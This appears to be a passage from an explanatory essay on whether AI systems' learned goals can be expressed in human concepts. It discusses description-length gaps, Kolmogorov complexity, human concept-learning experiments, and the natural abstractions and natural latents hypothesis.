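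Where translation fails, Cappelen and Dever suggest "bridging", or finding human content that resembles or overlaps with the system's. Another option is to adopt the system's content by introducing a new word. They warn that this can be too easy, since people could define "gloobish" as "having the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes" and understand no more than before. Goal hypotheses can be empty in the same way. "It pursues whatever makes this feature active" may be true, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the system will do.

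Cappelen and Dever call their work exploratory, and argue that such content is possible, not that any existing system has it. In one of their examples, someone says that their pet rock is telling them it's snowing, and that rocks mean things through the arrangement of their quartz crystals. That person owes an explanation of why crystals would give a rock meaning at all. Likewise, anyone who claims that a system has a goal beyond human concepts should show that the supposed goal explains where the system goes and what it does when something blocks its way, as a goal would.

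### No words, or no fact

When nobody can say what a system's goal is, the goal may have a definite content that people can't express, or there may be no fact about which of several contents it has. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) treats a representation as more ambiguous when probability is spread more evenly across its possible interpretations. But when observers assign equal probability to every goal on a list, they may lack information, there may be no further fact to learn, or the true goal may be missing from the list.

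Better predictions can help to distinguish a goal whose content is indeterminate from one that people have no concept for. If biologists could predict every snap of the frog's tongue and still disagreed about whether it was after flies, a new concept would not help them. They already have words for all the candidates but lack an agreed theory of content. The imaginary factor behind the falling lifespans is different, because each new case either has it or doesn't, and every human description gets some cases wrong. Only the lifespan example involves a goal or concept that people can't name, so showing that goals are indeterminate does not show that they are alien.

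### What looking inside adds

Intervening on a network's internal features can help distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same behaviour. If the CoinRun agent wants the coin and wrongly believes that it is at the far right, something in the network should represent the coin's supposed location. Changing that representation should send the agent somewhere else, much as changing Othello-GPT's representation of the board changed its moves. If the agent simply goes right, there should be no such representation. Failing to find one would be only weak evidence that the agent simply goes right, because the researchers might have looked for it in the wrong form, as they first did with Othello-GPT. But if changing the representation redirected the agent, that would be good evidence that it had a mistaken belief about the coin's location.

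Interventions can also show which properties a system responds to, which we need to know to apply Neander's theory. Landau and Keren similarly argue that working out what a state represents requires tracing how the rest of the network uses it.

Even after we find the right feature, it can be hard to describe. Lettvin and colleagues recorded from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve while they moved a wide range of objects in front of its eye. They then looked for what the objects that excited each fibre had in common. One group of fibres responded to small objects and to the corner of a dark square, but not to its straight edge. A dotted pattern moving as a whole had little or no effect, but a single dot moving against the pattern did. If a small object stopped in view, these fibres kept firing until a tenth of a second of darkness silenced them. "Small dark moving thing" is therefore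 only a rough description of what they detect. Lettvin and colleagues gave a better one in ordinary English, but they needed several paragraphs.

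## Description length as a measure of how unfamiliar a goal is

A frog's optic nerve can signal a small moving object with one active fibre, while Lettvin and colleagues needed several paragraphs of English to describe what activates that fibre. Comparing the length of the signal with the length of the English description roughly measures how unfamiliar a concept is, and the same comparison works for goals.

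Description length is the length of the shortest statement of something in a given vocabulary. Take a human vocabulary $H$ and the network's own features $N$, and write $L_H(g)$ and $L_N(g)$ for the description lengths of a goal $g$ in each. The measure is

$$\text{gap}(g) = L_H(g) - L_N(g)$$

A large positive gap means that the goal has a short description in the network's features and a long one in the human vocabulary $H$, so people are unlikely to think of it. The length in $H$ alone would not show this, because a goal made of forty unrelated conditions has a long description in any vocabulary, and its gap may still be zero.

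Description length is easiest to count when descriptions consist of yes-or-no features joined by "and", "or" and "not". The usual unit is the literal, which is one mention of a feature or its negation, so "red and not round" has two literals.

### Red, round and big

Suppose that every object is red or not, round or not, and big or not, and that people have words for exactly these properties. The network has three different features. In their definitions, XOR ("exclusive or") means that exactly one of two things is true:

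$$u = \text{red XOR round}, \qquad v = \text{round XOR big}, \qquad w = \text{big}$$

These features carry the same information as the human words, since $w$ gives the size, $v$ and $w$ together give the shape, and $u$ and the shape give the colour. Suppose the network steers towards objects for which $u$ and $v$ are both true. That goal takes two literals in $N$. In human terms, it is "either red, big and not round, or small, round and not red". This takes six literals, counting "small" as "not big", so the gap is four.

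Any formula for this goal that uses only "and", "or" and "not" must mention features at least six times. Painting an object red makes it a target if it is big and not round, but stops it being a target if it is small and round. If a formula mentions red only once, painting objects red can change the result in only one direction, so a formula for this goal has to include both "red" and "not red". The same is true of "round" and "big".

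A goal can also be short in human concepts but long in the network's features. An object is red exactly when an odd number of $u$, $v$ and $w$ are true. In or-of-ands form, which joins the cases with "or", this takes four cases of three literals each, or 12 literals in all. Factoring reduces this to 10. Replacing red, round and big with $u$, $v$ and $w$ turns any human formula into an equally long network formula, so both vocabularies have the same number of goals at every length. The differences between a goal's length in one vocabulary and its length in the other therefore add up to zero over all 256 possible goals. Strange features alone don't make a typical goal unfamiliar; training would also have to favour goals that are short in $N$.

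People often turn description lengths into expectations by giving each hypothesis a weight of $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is its length in bits. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the reason, which is that at most $2^k$ rules can have descriptions of $k$ bits or fewer. Halving the weight with each extra bit keeps the total from exceeding one, provided that no description is the beginning of another. If we treat a literal as one bit, "$u$ and $v$" gets a weight of 1/64 in $H$ and 1/4 in $N$, so it starts out 16 times less likely for someone who thinks in human terms. The true penalty is larger because there are six literals to choose from, so each takes about 2.6 bits to specify, and the four extra literals in $H$ cut the weight by a factor of about 1,300.

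The gap also indicates how much longer it would take to find the goal by search. Someone who tried hypotheses in order of length would go through up to $2^k$ of them before finishing those of $k$ bits, so a gap of 30 bits would make the search about a billion times longer. People don't search like this, but the calculation gives an idea of how small a gap can make a goal too hard to guess.

Now suppose that training shows the network only big objects.

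| Object | $u$ | $v$ | Target of "$u$ and $v$"? | Target of "red and not round"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big, red, round | no | no | no | no |
| Big, red, not round | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Big, not red, round | yes | no | no | no |
| Big, not red, not round | no | yes | no | no |
| Small, red, round | no | yes | no | no |
| Small, red, not round | yes | no | no | yes |
| Small, not red, round | yes | yes | yes | no |
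| Small, not red, not round | no | no | no | no |

"Red and not round" fits all the training objects. Among small objects, however, the network ignores those that are red and not round and goes for those that are round and not red. The wrong hypothesis is two literals long in $H$ and the true goal is six, so a human observer who weights by length prefers the wrong hypothesis by 16 to 1, and no number of big objects will change those odds. In $N$ the same wrong hypothesis takes five literals ("$u$, and $v$ and $w$ both true or both false"), so an observer who used the network's features would prefer the right goal by 8 to 1 on the same evidence. As with green and grue, the preferred hypothesis depends on the vocabulary, and here the odds can be calculated.

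### Why a famous theorem helps so little

There is a theorem that seems to make the choice of vocabulary harmless. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For a programming language $A$,

$$K_A(x) = \min\{|p| : A(p) = x\}$$

where $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently arrived at the invariance theorem in the 1960s, as Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) recount in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* For any two general-purpose languages $A$ and $B$, there is a constant $c$ such that for every object $x$

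$$|K_A(x) - K_B(x)| \le c$$

The proof puts an interpreter for $B$, written in $A$, in front of the shortest program for $x$ in $B$. The result is a program for $x$ in $A$ that is longer only by the length of the interpreter. The same works in reverse, so $c$ is about the length of the longer interpreter and does not depend on $x$. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of LISP and Python, where the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings.

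For goals, the interpreter is a dictionary that defines each of the network's features in human terms. If both vocabularies allow definitions and general computation, $L_H$ can't exceed $L_N$ by more than the length of that dictionary (plus a little for the grammar), however complicated the goal. In the toy example, $u$ and $v$ take four literals each to define and $w$ takes one, so the dictionary is nine literals long. The theorem guarantees that people can state the two-literal goal in at most about eleven literals, definitions included, though they can already state it in six.

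For a real network, the only dictionary anyone is sure to have is the network itself. One standard measure of a model's description length is its number of parameters times the bits per parameter. A small network with a million 32-bit parameters could need a dictionary of 32 million bits, and the guaranteed "human" statement of its goal would amount to "run this program and see which things it scores highly". That statement might help predict what the agent does, but nobody would call it a name for the goal or propose it as a hypothesis before having the program.

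The constant matters because goals can be short. Kolmogorov, quoted by Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff, expected reasonable languages to agree to within "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". His example was the text of *War and Peace*, for which a few hundred bits are negligible. But they are large compared with a goal of two literals, and a difference of even a hundred bits divides the weight of a hypothesis by $2^{100}$. For short sequences, *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the dependence on the language "a fundamental problem", and *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) notes that the constant can be arbitrarily large in practice. One can even build a language that reverses which of two given strings is simpler, as *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) explains. The toy vocabularies were not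 designed to reverse an ordering, but "red" is shorter than "$u$ and $v$" by five literals in $H$, and longer by eight in $N$, even after factoring.

The theorem implies that if people can describe a network's inputs and write programs, they can express any goal the network computes in human terms. At worst, the description is too long to be useful, so an "unnameable" goal has to mean something like a goal with no usably short description.

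### "And", "or" and XOR

A vocabulary's connectives affect description length as much as its features do. For example, a parity goal over ten features holds when an odd number of them are true. Its or-of-ands form contains all 512 combinations with an odd number of true features, each with ten literals, for a total of 5,120 literals. If we use nested brackets, splitting the features into two groups of five and then splitting those groups further, 112 literals are enough. With XOR as a connective, the goal takes ten.

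The goal and the ten features are the same in all three counts, so a large gap might only mean that the person measuring it left a connective out of $H$. English speakers, for example, can say "an odd number of these ten".

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Cognitive Thermometers*, show how description length depends on the connectives used, taking the 65,536 categories that four yes-or-no features allow. With nine connectives, every category can be described in at most eight symbols. With only NAND ("not both"), some need 16, and with only "or" and "not", some need 35. They add that Kolmogorov complexity does not remove the choice of description language, because the additive constant "merely relocates" it to how the mind encodes objects. For example, which quantifiers (words like "most" and "some") come out as simpler can depend on how researchers write them as strings of bits.

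Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik report simulations that try to infer the right connectives from which concepts people learn easily. The method succeeded in well under one per cent of cases, and success required few connectives, a strong bias towards simplicity and a favourable experimental design. Such data therefore seem unlikely to identify a single official $H$, and the prospects for $N$ are no better.

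### Nearly right descriptions and new words

Nobody needs a goal hypothesis to be exactly right everywhere, so a more practical version of the measure allows some errors. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest acceptable share of mistakes, and let

$$L_H^{\varepsilon}(g) = \min\{|h| : P(h(x) \ne g(x)) \le \varepsilon\}$$

where $h$ ranges over human descriptions and $P$ is the share of cases within some chosen range of situations. In the toy example, suppose that 2% of objects are small and that colours and shapes are evenly mixed. "Red and not round" is wrong about half the small objects, or 1% of all objects. If we accept 1% error, the description length in $H$ drops from six literals to two, the gap falls to zero, and the goal looks perfectly familiar.

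That is the right answer for someone who will only meet this mix of objects. But if half of all objects are small, the same description is wrong 25% of the time, which is no better than claiming the network has no goal. In a room full of small objects, it is wrong about every object the network pursues. An approximate description length is only as good as the range of situations used to compute it, so it is worth computing for several ranges.

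In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) taught language models made-up number words from labelled examples. They point out that "more than 5" and "more than 5 but not 7" differ on only one number out of about a hundred, so a model that had learned the simpler concept would score almost perfectly on a test of the other. They therefore discarded the longer concept whenever two were this similar. That makes sense in their experiment, but when we are trying to identify a model's learned goal, the longer concept may be the correct one.

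Instead of fixing a limit on errors, one can charge for them. The minimum description length principle, as *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) sets it out, picks the hypothesis $h$ that minimises

$$|h| + |D : h|$$

where $|D:h|$ is the length of the data $D$ given $h$. For a goal, that means a rule plus a list of its exceptions. Pointing out one exception among a million observations costs about 20 bits, so ten exceptions cost about 200. An observer who follows the principle will keep the simple rule and its list unless the true goal costs less than about 200 extra bits. If training produced no exceptions, the observer has no reason to pay anything extra.

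New words can shorten a description too. People could define "$u$" and "$v$" in their own terms for eight literals, and from then on state the goal in two. For this one goal it isn't worth it, since eight plus two is more than six. But "$u$ and not $v$", "$v$ and not $u$" and "neither" also cost six literals apiece in the old vocabulary, and a researcher who expects to discuss all four goals would pay 16 with the new words instead of 24. The invariance theorem relies on the same bookkeeping: however many goals a network's features can form, people pay for the dictionary once. A gap that looks hopeless for one agent might be quite affordable across a thousand agents with the same features. (People can also learn a word from examples instead of a definition, which has a different price.)

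### Feldman's amoebas

This measure is useful only if description length is related to what people find unfamiliar. The best-known evidence that it is comes from Feldman (2000), *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*. Feldman showed people drawings of "amoebas" whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. In each round, a rule determined which amoebas belonged to a new species. People saw all the members and non-members on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, then classified every amoeba one at a time.

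The rules covered 41 logically distinct types with three or four features, and 215 people took part. Feldman measured each rule by the number of literals in its shortest formula. People did worse as the formula got longer. They did better when the smaller of the two groups was labelled "examples", and the two effects together explained about half of the variation in performance. Chater (2000) suggested in *The logic of human learning*, a commentary on the result, that this length measures the "naturalness" of a concept.

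Feldman's result also seemed to solve the old puzzle of why some rules are harder to learn than others. Three yes-or-no features allow eight objects, and Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins had compared the six types of rule that pick out four of them. The easiest type depends on a single feature. The hardest is parity, which is what "red" looks like in the toy network's features. Feldman gave the six types lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10. This matches the order of difficulty Shepard and colleagues had found, in which the three types of length 6 were about equally hard.

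Some of those lengths were wrong. One of the types to which Feldman gave six literals has the form "not red and not both round and big, or red, big and not round", but this can be written with four, as "small and not red, or big and not round". Vigo (2006) pointed out in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* that shorter formulas existed and that the predicted order of difficulty fails when they are used. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird (2013) list the correct lengths in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* as 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10. By those lengths, the second and third types should be equally hard, but people find the second easier.

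Goodwin and Johnson-Laird also point out that the label effect accounts for almost 20 of the 50 percentage points that Feldman's theory explained, so length contributes less than the full 50. They add that the predictions get much worse if exclusive "or" (XOR) is allowed as a connective. This is arguably more informative about $H$ than damaging to the measure. With XOR, parity of three features would take only three literals, yet people find it the hardest of the six, so XOR is probably not a simple connective in human thought.

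The finding of theirs that counts most against the red-round-big example comes from an experiment with three switches that control a light. People learned which positions turned the light on and then described the rule. Only 2% of their descriptions were the shortest possible with "and", "or" and "not". One rule should have been difficult according to every theory, but people found it easy because they could describe it as "all on or all off". The network's goal, "$u$ and $v$", has the same logical form, so it also has a short English description: a target has all of the properties red, big and not round, or none of them. With "all or none" as a connective, this description needs three literals instead of six. The gap between the goal's description lengths in $H$ and $N$ then shrinks from four to one, and the goal is half as likely in $H$ as in $N$ instead of a sixteenth as likely.

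Other theories predict difficulty about as well without using length. In *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, Vigo (2009) argues that difficulty depends on invariance, roughly how often changing a feature leaves an object in the category. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird count the separate cases a person must keep in mind after dropping irrelevant features. This count explains 57% of the variation in Feldman's data. Length is a fair stand-in for difficulty, but a difference of one or two literals is weak evidence that one concept is harder than another.

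Artificial learners show a similar pattern. Carcassi and Szymanik (2022), in *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, found that the effort networks need to learn a category broadly follows its logical complexity, though how closely depends on the connectives. When Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2-72B, a language model from 2024, its average accuracy fell from 90% on concepts with one operator to 74% on concepts with five. Researchers chose the features in these experiments, so the results show at most that people and networks find similar combinations easy, not that they share a vocabulary. They do not show whether a network that builds its own features from pixels ends up with red, round and big or with $u$, $v$ and $w$.

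Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik prefer to measure ease of learning directly, since that requires no choice of connectives. In their experiments, networks learned "at least 4" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2", and the quantifiers' order of difficulty was largely the same for two quite different network designs. They conjecture that all sufficiently general learners share one such order, but admit that this is false unless restricted to sufficiently natural meanings. With that restriction, the conjecture can't be used to rule out unfamiliar goals in advance, since these would be easy for the network and hard for people.

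### Who can compute it, and in whose words

Feldman's wrong lengths are a small example of a general problem. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object. Running all programs from the shortest upwards until one produces the object does not work, because some programs never finish and no general method identifies them. Researchers often use a weaker language instead. *A theory of memory for binary sequences* describes one for human memory, built from routines such as loops. It can express any sequence but is simple enough for researchers to compute lengths explicitly. The search can still be very slow in a weaker language, so Feldman used approximate methods, which missed shorter formulas even with only three features.

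Showing that a goal has a short human description only requires stating one, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every short description, which is feasible in toy languages and hardly anywhere else. A report of a large gap therefore usually means that nobody has found a short description yet, and that can change quickly, as Nanda's "mine" and "yours" example shows. The length in $N$ is also only an upper estimate and depends on having found the right features, so an estimated gap can be too small as well as too large.

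Human vocabulary isn't fixed either. *The language of geometry* reports that the length of the shortest expression for a sequence of positions predicted very well how often educated adults misremembered it. The researchers reached similar conclusions for children and for the Munduruku, an indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon, with a smaller set of instructions. The gap between a network and humans therefore depends on which people are compared with the network, and when. This is tolerable as long as whoever reports the number specifies the people, who for goal hypotheses should be those who will propose them.

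A harder objection is that something with a long description can still be familiar. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird define beer as an alcoholic drink, usually made from malted grain, flavoured with hops and brewed by slow fermentation, yet it is a familiar concept. *An Efficient Communication Analysis of Modal Typology* applies Feldman's measure to words for possibility and necessity, and gives "might" a length of two because it combines weak force with a concern for what is known, though English speakers use it as one word. If $H$ contains only basic properties, the measure will count many everyday concepts as unfamiliar.

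The obvious fix is to put every established word into $H$, so that "beer" takes one literal. A literal that picks one word out of 50,000 takes about 16 bits to specify, compared with fewer than three in the toy example. But this length is the same for every word, so beer no longer takes more bits to describe than bread.

Some descriptions stay long after this but are still easy to understand. Suppose a network has one feature that is active for any of thirty particular, unrelated household objects. A goal built on that feature takes one literal in $N$ and thirty in $H$, which is a large gap, but anyone could use the list to check whether an object is on it. People could not easily guess the list beforehand, though. A large gap is therefore a reason to expect that people will fail to think of a goal, but a much weaker reason to expect that they would fail to understand it if given the description.

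## The natural abstractions hypothesis

In the red, round and big example, the network's features mixed up the human ones because the example was built that way. A real network learns its features from data about the world people live in. If that world makes some summaries much more useful than others, networks and people might settle on the same ones, and most learned goals would then have short human descriptions. This is roughly the natural abstractions hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed. A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that many different learners would arrive at because of how the world is.

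### Three claims

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits the hypothesis into three claims. One, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that matters far away from it. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but little except its angle of rotation affects the rest of the machine. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each of its hairs is bending, because noise drowns out the hairs' effects before they reach the mouse. What matters also depends on the distance, since the gear's rotation matters a metre away but not in another galaxy.

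Convergence is the claim that many kinds of learner find and use roughly the same summaries. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

Abstractability is hard to dispute, since science would hardly work without it. The other two claims are more speculative, and neither follows from it. For example, networks could all learn the same summaries, but ones that people have never noticed. Even if every human concept is a natural abstraction, people may not yet have concepts for some natural abstractions.

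Wentworth's answer to this last worry is that people can learn the concepts they lack. People who have never come across snow probably have no concept of it, but they recognise it at once as a kind of thing when they see it. He expects the same of unfamiliar concepts in AI systems, at least until the hardware is so large that a system can use concepts that don't fit in a human brain. If he is right, when people lack a concept that a network's goal depends on, a few examples should usually be enough to teach it to them.

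### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the current mathematical version of the idea. A latent is a variable that isn't observed directly but is used in a model to explain observations, such as the temperature of a gas in a model of how its molecules move. The setup has two parts of a system, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and a latent $\Lambda$.

The latent mediates between the parts if they are independent given its value:

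$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

This means that anything one part reveals about the other is already in $\Lambda$. The latent is redundant if either part alone determines it, so that there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, because any one patch shows it. A natural latent is a variable that is redundant in this way and also accounts for everything the parts reveal about each other. Temperature is a natural latent for two well-separated chunks of gas at equilibrium. A thermometer in either chunk gives the same reading, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk reveal nothing more about those in the other.

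Real cases are only approximate, so both conditions have versions with errors measured in bits. $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty left about $Y$ for someone who knows $X$, and $I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda)$ is the information that the two parts still carry about each other once $\Lambda$ is known. The approximate conditions are

$$I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}}, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \varepsilon_{\text{red}}, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

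### Why any mediator determines any redundant latent

By the central theorem, any latent $M$ that mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$ determines any latent $R$ that is redundant across them, even if the two latents come from different models.

The proof for the exact case is short. Once $M$ is fixed at some value, the two parts are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. Both equal $R$, so $R$ is independent of itself. If $R$ takes a certain value with probability $p$, then the chance that $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ both take that value is $p^2$, because they are independent. That chance is also $p$, because they are the same quantity. So $p = p^2$, which means $p$ is 0 or 1, and $R$ can't vary once $M$ is fixed.

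With errors, the same argument becomes a chain of inequalities:

$$\begin{aligned} H(R \mid M) &= I(R; X_1 \mid M) + H(R \mid M, X_1) \\ &\le I(R, X_2; X_1 \mid M) + \varepsilon_{\text{red}} \\ &= I(X_1; X_2 \mid M) + I(R; X_1 \mid M, X_2) + \varepsilon_{\text{red}} \\ &\le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}} \end{aligned}$$

The first line splits the uncertainty about $R$ into the part $X_1$ would resolve and the part that would remain. The remaining part is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$, because $X_1$ nearly determines $R$. Adding $X_2$ to $R$ in the other term cannot decrease it. The third line splits the resulting term into the information $X_1$ gives about $X_2$ and the information it gives about $R$ once $X_2$ is known. The first is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$, because $M$ mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$. The second is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$,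 because $X_2$ also nearly determines $R$.

### Two thousand flips of a coin

Suppose that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, but the person flipping it doesn't know this and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. They flip it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The share of heads in each batch typically falls within about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.015$$

of the true bias. They might get 712 heads and then 693.

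The coin's bias mediates exactly between the two batches. Someone who doesn't know the bias and sees 712 heads in the first batch has good reason to expect about 700 in the second. Once they learn that the bias is 0.7, the first batch no longer helps them predict the second.

Redundancy holds only roughly, since no finite batch reveals the bias exactly. Rounding to the nearest tenth helps, because each batch of this coin then gives 0.7 more than 99.9% of the time. But to the nearest hundredth, a batch gives 0.70 only about 27% of the time, and for a coin with a bias of 0.65, even rounding to the nearest tenth gives 0.6 about as often as 0.7. Coarser rounding also weakens mediation. Someone who knows only that the bias is between 0.65 and 0.75 should still raise their forecast for the second batch after seeing 740 heads in the first. The choice of rounding is therefore a compromise between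 redundancy and mediation.

Wentworth and Lorell work out a very coarse version, which records only whether most of the first 1,000 flips were heads. The first batch determines this exactly, and the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. The bias mediates with no error, so by the theorem it determines the majority to within $0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12$ bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately halves the bound to 0.058, because one of them is zero. A direct calculation gives about 0.04, so the bound is fairly tight here. The majority is not a natural latent, though, because it doesn't mediate. A coin that lands mostly heads could have a bias of 0.55 or 0.95.

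A looser definition avoids rounding. It requires only that someone who has seen one batch learns almost nothing more about the latent from the other. The exact bias does reasonably well by that standard, because the first batch supplies about 4.4 bits about it and the second adds about half a bit. Wentworth and Lorell call latents of this looser kind stochastic and those of the stricter kind deterministic. In August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they claimed to prove that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, an approximate deterministic one does too. They later noted in the online version of *Natural Latents* that the proof had a fatal flaw. They posted a new proof in August 2026, which deserves some caution because it is recent and the first one failed. The theorem about mediators and redundant latents doesn't depend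 on the new proof.

### What this guarantees about translation

Two agents, Alice and Bob, may make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but explain them with different latents. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so any mediating latent that Bob uses determines it. If both latents are natural, each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse, that if Alice's latent mediates, it is guaranteed to be determined by Bob's only if it is natural. Bob's latent could be a complete record of $X_1$ or a complete record of $X_2$, since either mediates trivially, and Alice's latent is a function of each only if it is redundant.

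The guarantee requires that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of everything they might observe in the two parts, agree on how to divide the system into those parts, and each have a latent that accounts for the whole connection between the parts. The theorem also does not apply where no natural latent exists. An exact natural latent exists only if some quantity can be determined from either part alone and the parts are otherwise unrelated.

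People can express a network's concept, including one that defines its goal, only if that concept is a function of their own concepts. The theorem guarantees this when the network's concept is the natural one and the human concepts mediate. If the human concept is the natural one instead, the theorem guarantees that it can be recovered from the network's latent, which might also contain much that people have no concept for.

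Even a perfect translation can be long, because natural latents are unique only up to relabelling and description length depends on the labels. Suppose two clear photographs of the same object each show whether it is red, round and big, and nothing else connects the photographs. The list of those three answers is then a natural latent across them. So is the toy network's list of $u$, $v$ and $w$, and by the theorem each list determines the other. Yet the goal "$u$ and $v$" is still three times as long in the human vocabulary as in the network's.

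A translation can also be impossible to compute in practice. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to calculate but, as far as anyone knows, practically impossible to reverse. If such a function gives every input a different output, the output completely determines the input. By the theorem's standard no information is lost, yet nobody could recover the input in practice. Wentworth accepts this objection, and replied that his main line of work had become how abstractions are encoded.

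Two concepts that divide things differently can also pass as near-perfect translations of each other if the disputed cases were rare in the data. Wentworth and Lorell's standard for approximate translation, like that of *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, is that little uncertainty remains on average. An average of 0.12 bits could mean that the translation is perfect in 88% of cases and no better than a coin toss in the other 12%, so it is wrong 6% of the time. A case that comes up once in a million observations adds at most a millionth of a bit per yes-or-no question.

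### Which parts?

The definitions depend on how you divide the system. Suppose that two particles are always on the same side of a line. You can work out which side from the position of either particle, so that information is redundant. But physicists often describe a pair of particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. In that description, you can work out the side only from the centre of mass, so the information is no longer redundant, although the particles haven't changed.

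Wentworth replies that physics gives a reason to prefer some divisions over others. Influences travel locally, he argues, so it makes sense to treat each small region of space as a part, and no ordinary creature receives its sensory data as mixtures of five distant regions. In his view, it doesn't matter how someone describes the contents of each region. The critics answer that a centre of mass is a reasonable variable, and that a theory of abstraction shouldn't have to rule it out.

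This is similar to the problem of green and grue, where the starting vocabulary determined which concept looked simple. It is less serious when a person and a network look at the same game screen, since both can divide it into the same patches. It is harder to resolve when the parts are themselves concepts, because agreeing on them would require some of the shared ontology that the theorem was meant to establish.

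### Sensors and purposes

*Abstractions are not Natural* raises a different objection. It accepts the mathematics but argues that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar, rather than because of how the world is structured. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and someone who has never encountered a computer won't form the concept "laptop". A tarantula won't form the concept of Bulgaria even if it is exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history.

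The essay's best example is a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels, in which an agent moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. One agent scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white pixel in the bottom half. If it has unlimited memory, it can store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels and needs no abstractions. If training penalises long programs, it will probably group the pixels into a top half and a bottom half. A second agent scores for white pixels around the edge and black ones in the middle. It has the same view of the grid and the same memory limit, but it will probably group the pixels into a rim and a centre. The essay concludes that the hypothesis needs so many conditions about similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals that it risks becoming trivial.

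In a reply to the essay, a defender of the hypothesis accepts only the condition about the environment. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. Different constraints and goals shouldn't prevent convergence either, if they push towards general-purpose ability and the system achieves it. On this view, each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. Weak or narrow systems use some of them, and capable general systems can use nearly all, because otherwise they would be wrong or need absurd amounts of computation, for example to simulate every particle. The defender says that a failure to converge under different pressures or goals would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis.

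That is a real prediction, but the proviso about ability weakens it, because anyone who finds a system with odd concepts can be told that it was too narrow or not yet capable enough. This reply clearly applies to the pixel agents. It also applies, more awkwardly, to Go programs that beat professionals and still misjudge stones in a ring, since they can do nothing except play Go. The hypothesis may well be true of very general systems, but it predicts much less about the narrow agents in which researchers have studied learned goals.

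Researchers have also run few direct tests of the hypothesis. Wentworth began the project to run experiments, but for several years it mostly produced theory, apart from some simple checks on networks trained to read handwritten digits. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the subject full time. Most of the evidence for convergence comes from other work, such as measurements of how similar different models' representations are.

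### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

According to the convergent abstraction hypothesis, a less ambitious alternative that appeared in May 2026, learners arrive at similar abstractions when they face similar pressures in similar environments, just as sharks, dolphins and ichthyosaurs (extinct marine reptiles) evolved similar bodies. All three needed to swim fast and faced the same resistance from water, but they also all started with a spine. Squid hunt in the same water without one and look nothing like sharks. Convergence can therefore be widespread and still depend on an unstated shared feature.

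For abstractions, the shared pressures include the need to save memory, the physics of everyday objects and, for many AI systems, training data that people produced. The hypothesis correctly predicts that networks will form concepts like "apple". It also predicts that agreement will fail when something the learners had in common is missing. Ordinary image classifiers agree with people about photographs of apples, but a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label the apple a toaster with high confidence. Classifiers that have to give consistent answers at several resolutions come much closer to human judgement on these altered photographs. So the human-like concept emerged from ordinary photographs, but only in networks with an extra constraint.

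One reply, which is fair for wings, is that the two hypotheses describe the same thing. Wings evolved several times because the physics of flight allows few designs, so it seems odd to ask whether the wings or the physics explain the convergence. But the hypotheses have different implications for a concept on which a person and a network have agreed in every test so far. If the agreement comes from the world, it should survive a change of architecture or objective. If it comes from shared pressures, it may not survive strong optimisation, meaning an intensive search for whatever scores highest on the network's version of the concept. The search will favour cases that the network scores highly for reasons people would reject, and ordinary data contain few of these. The classifiers are evidence that this happens with visual concepts, but they don't show how often it happens with the concepts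 that define an agent's goal.

### Whether the theorems reach goals

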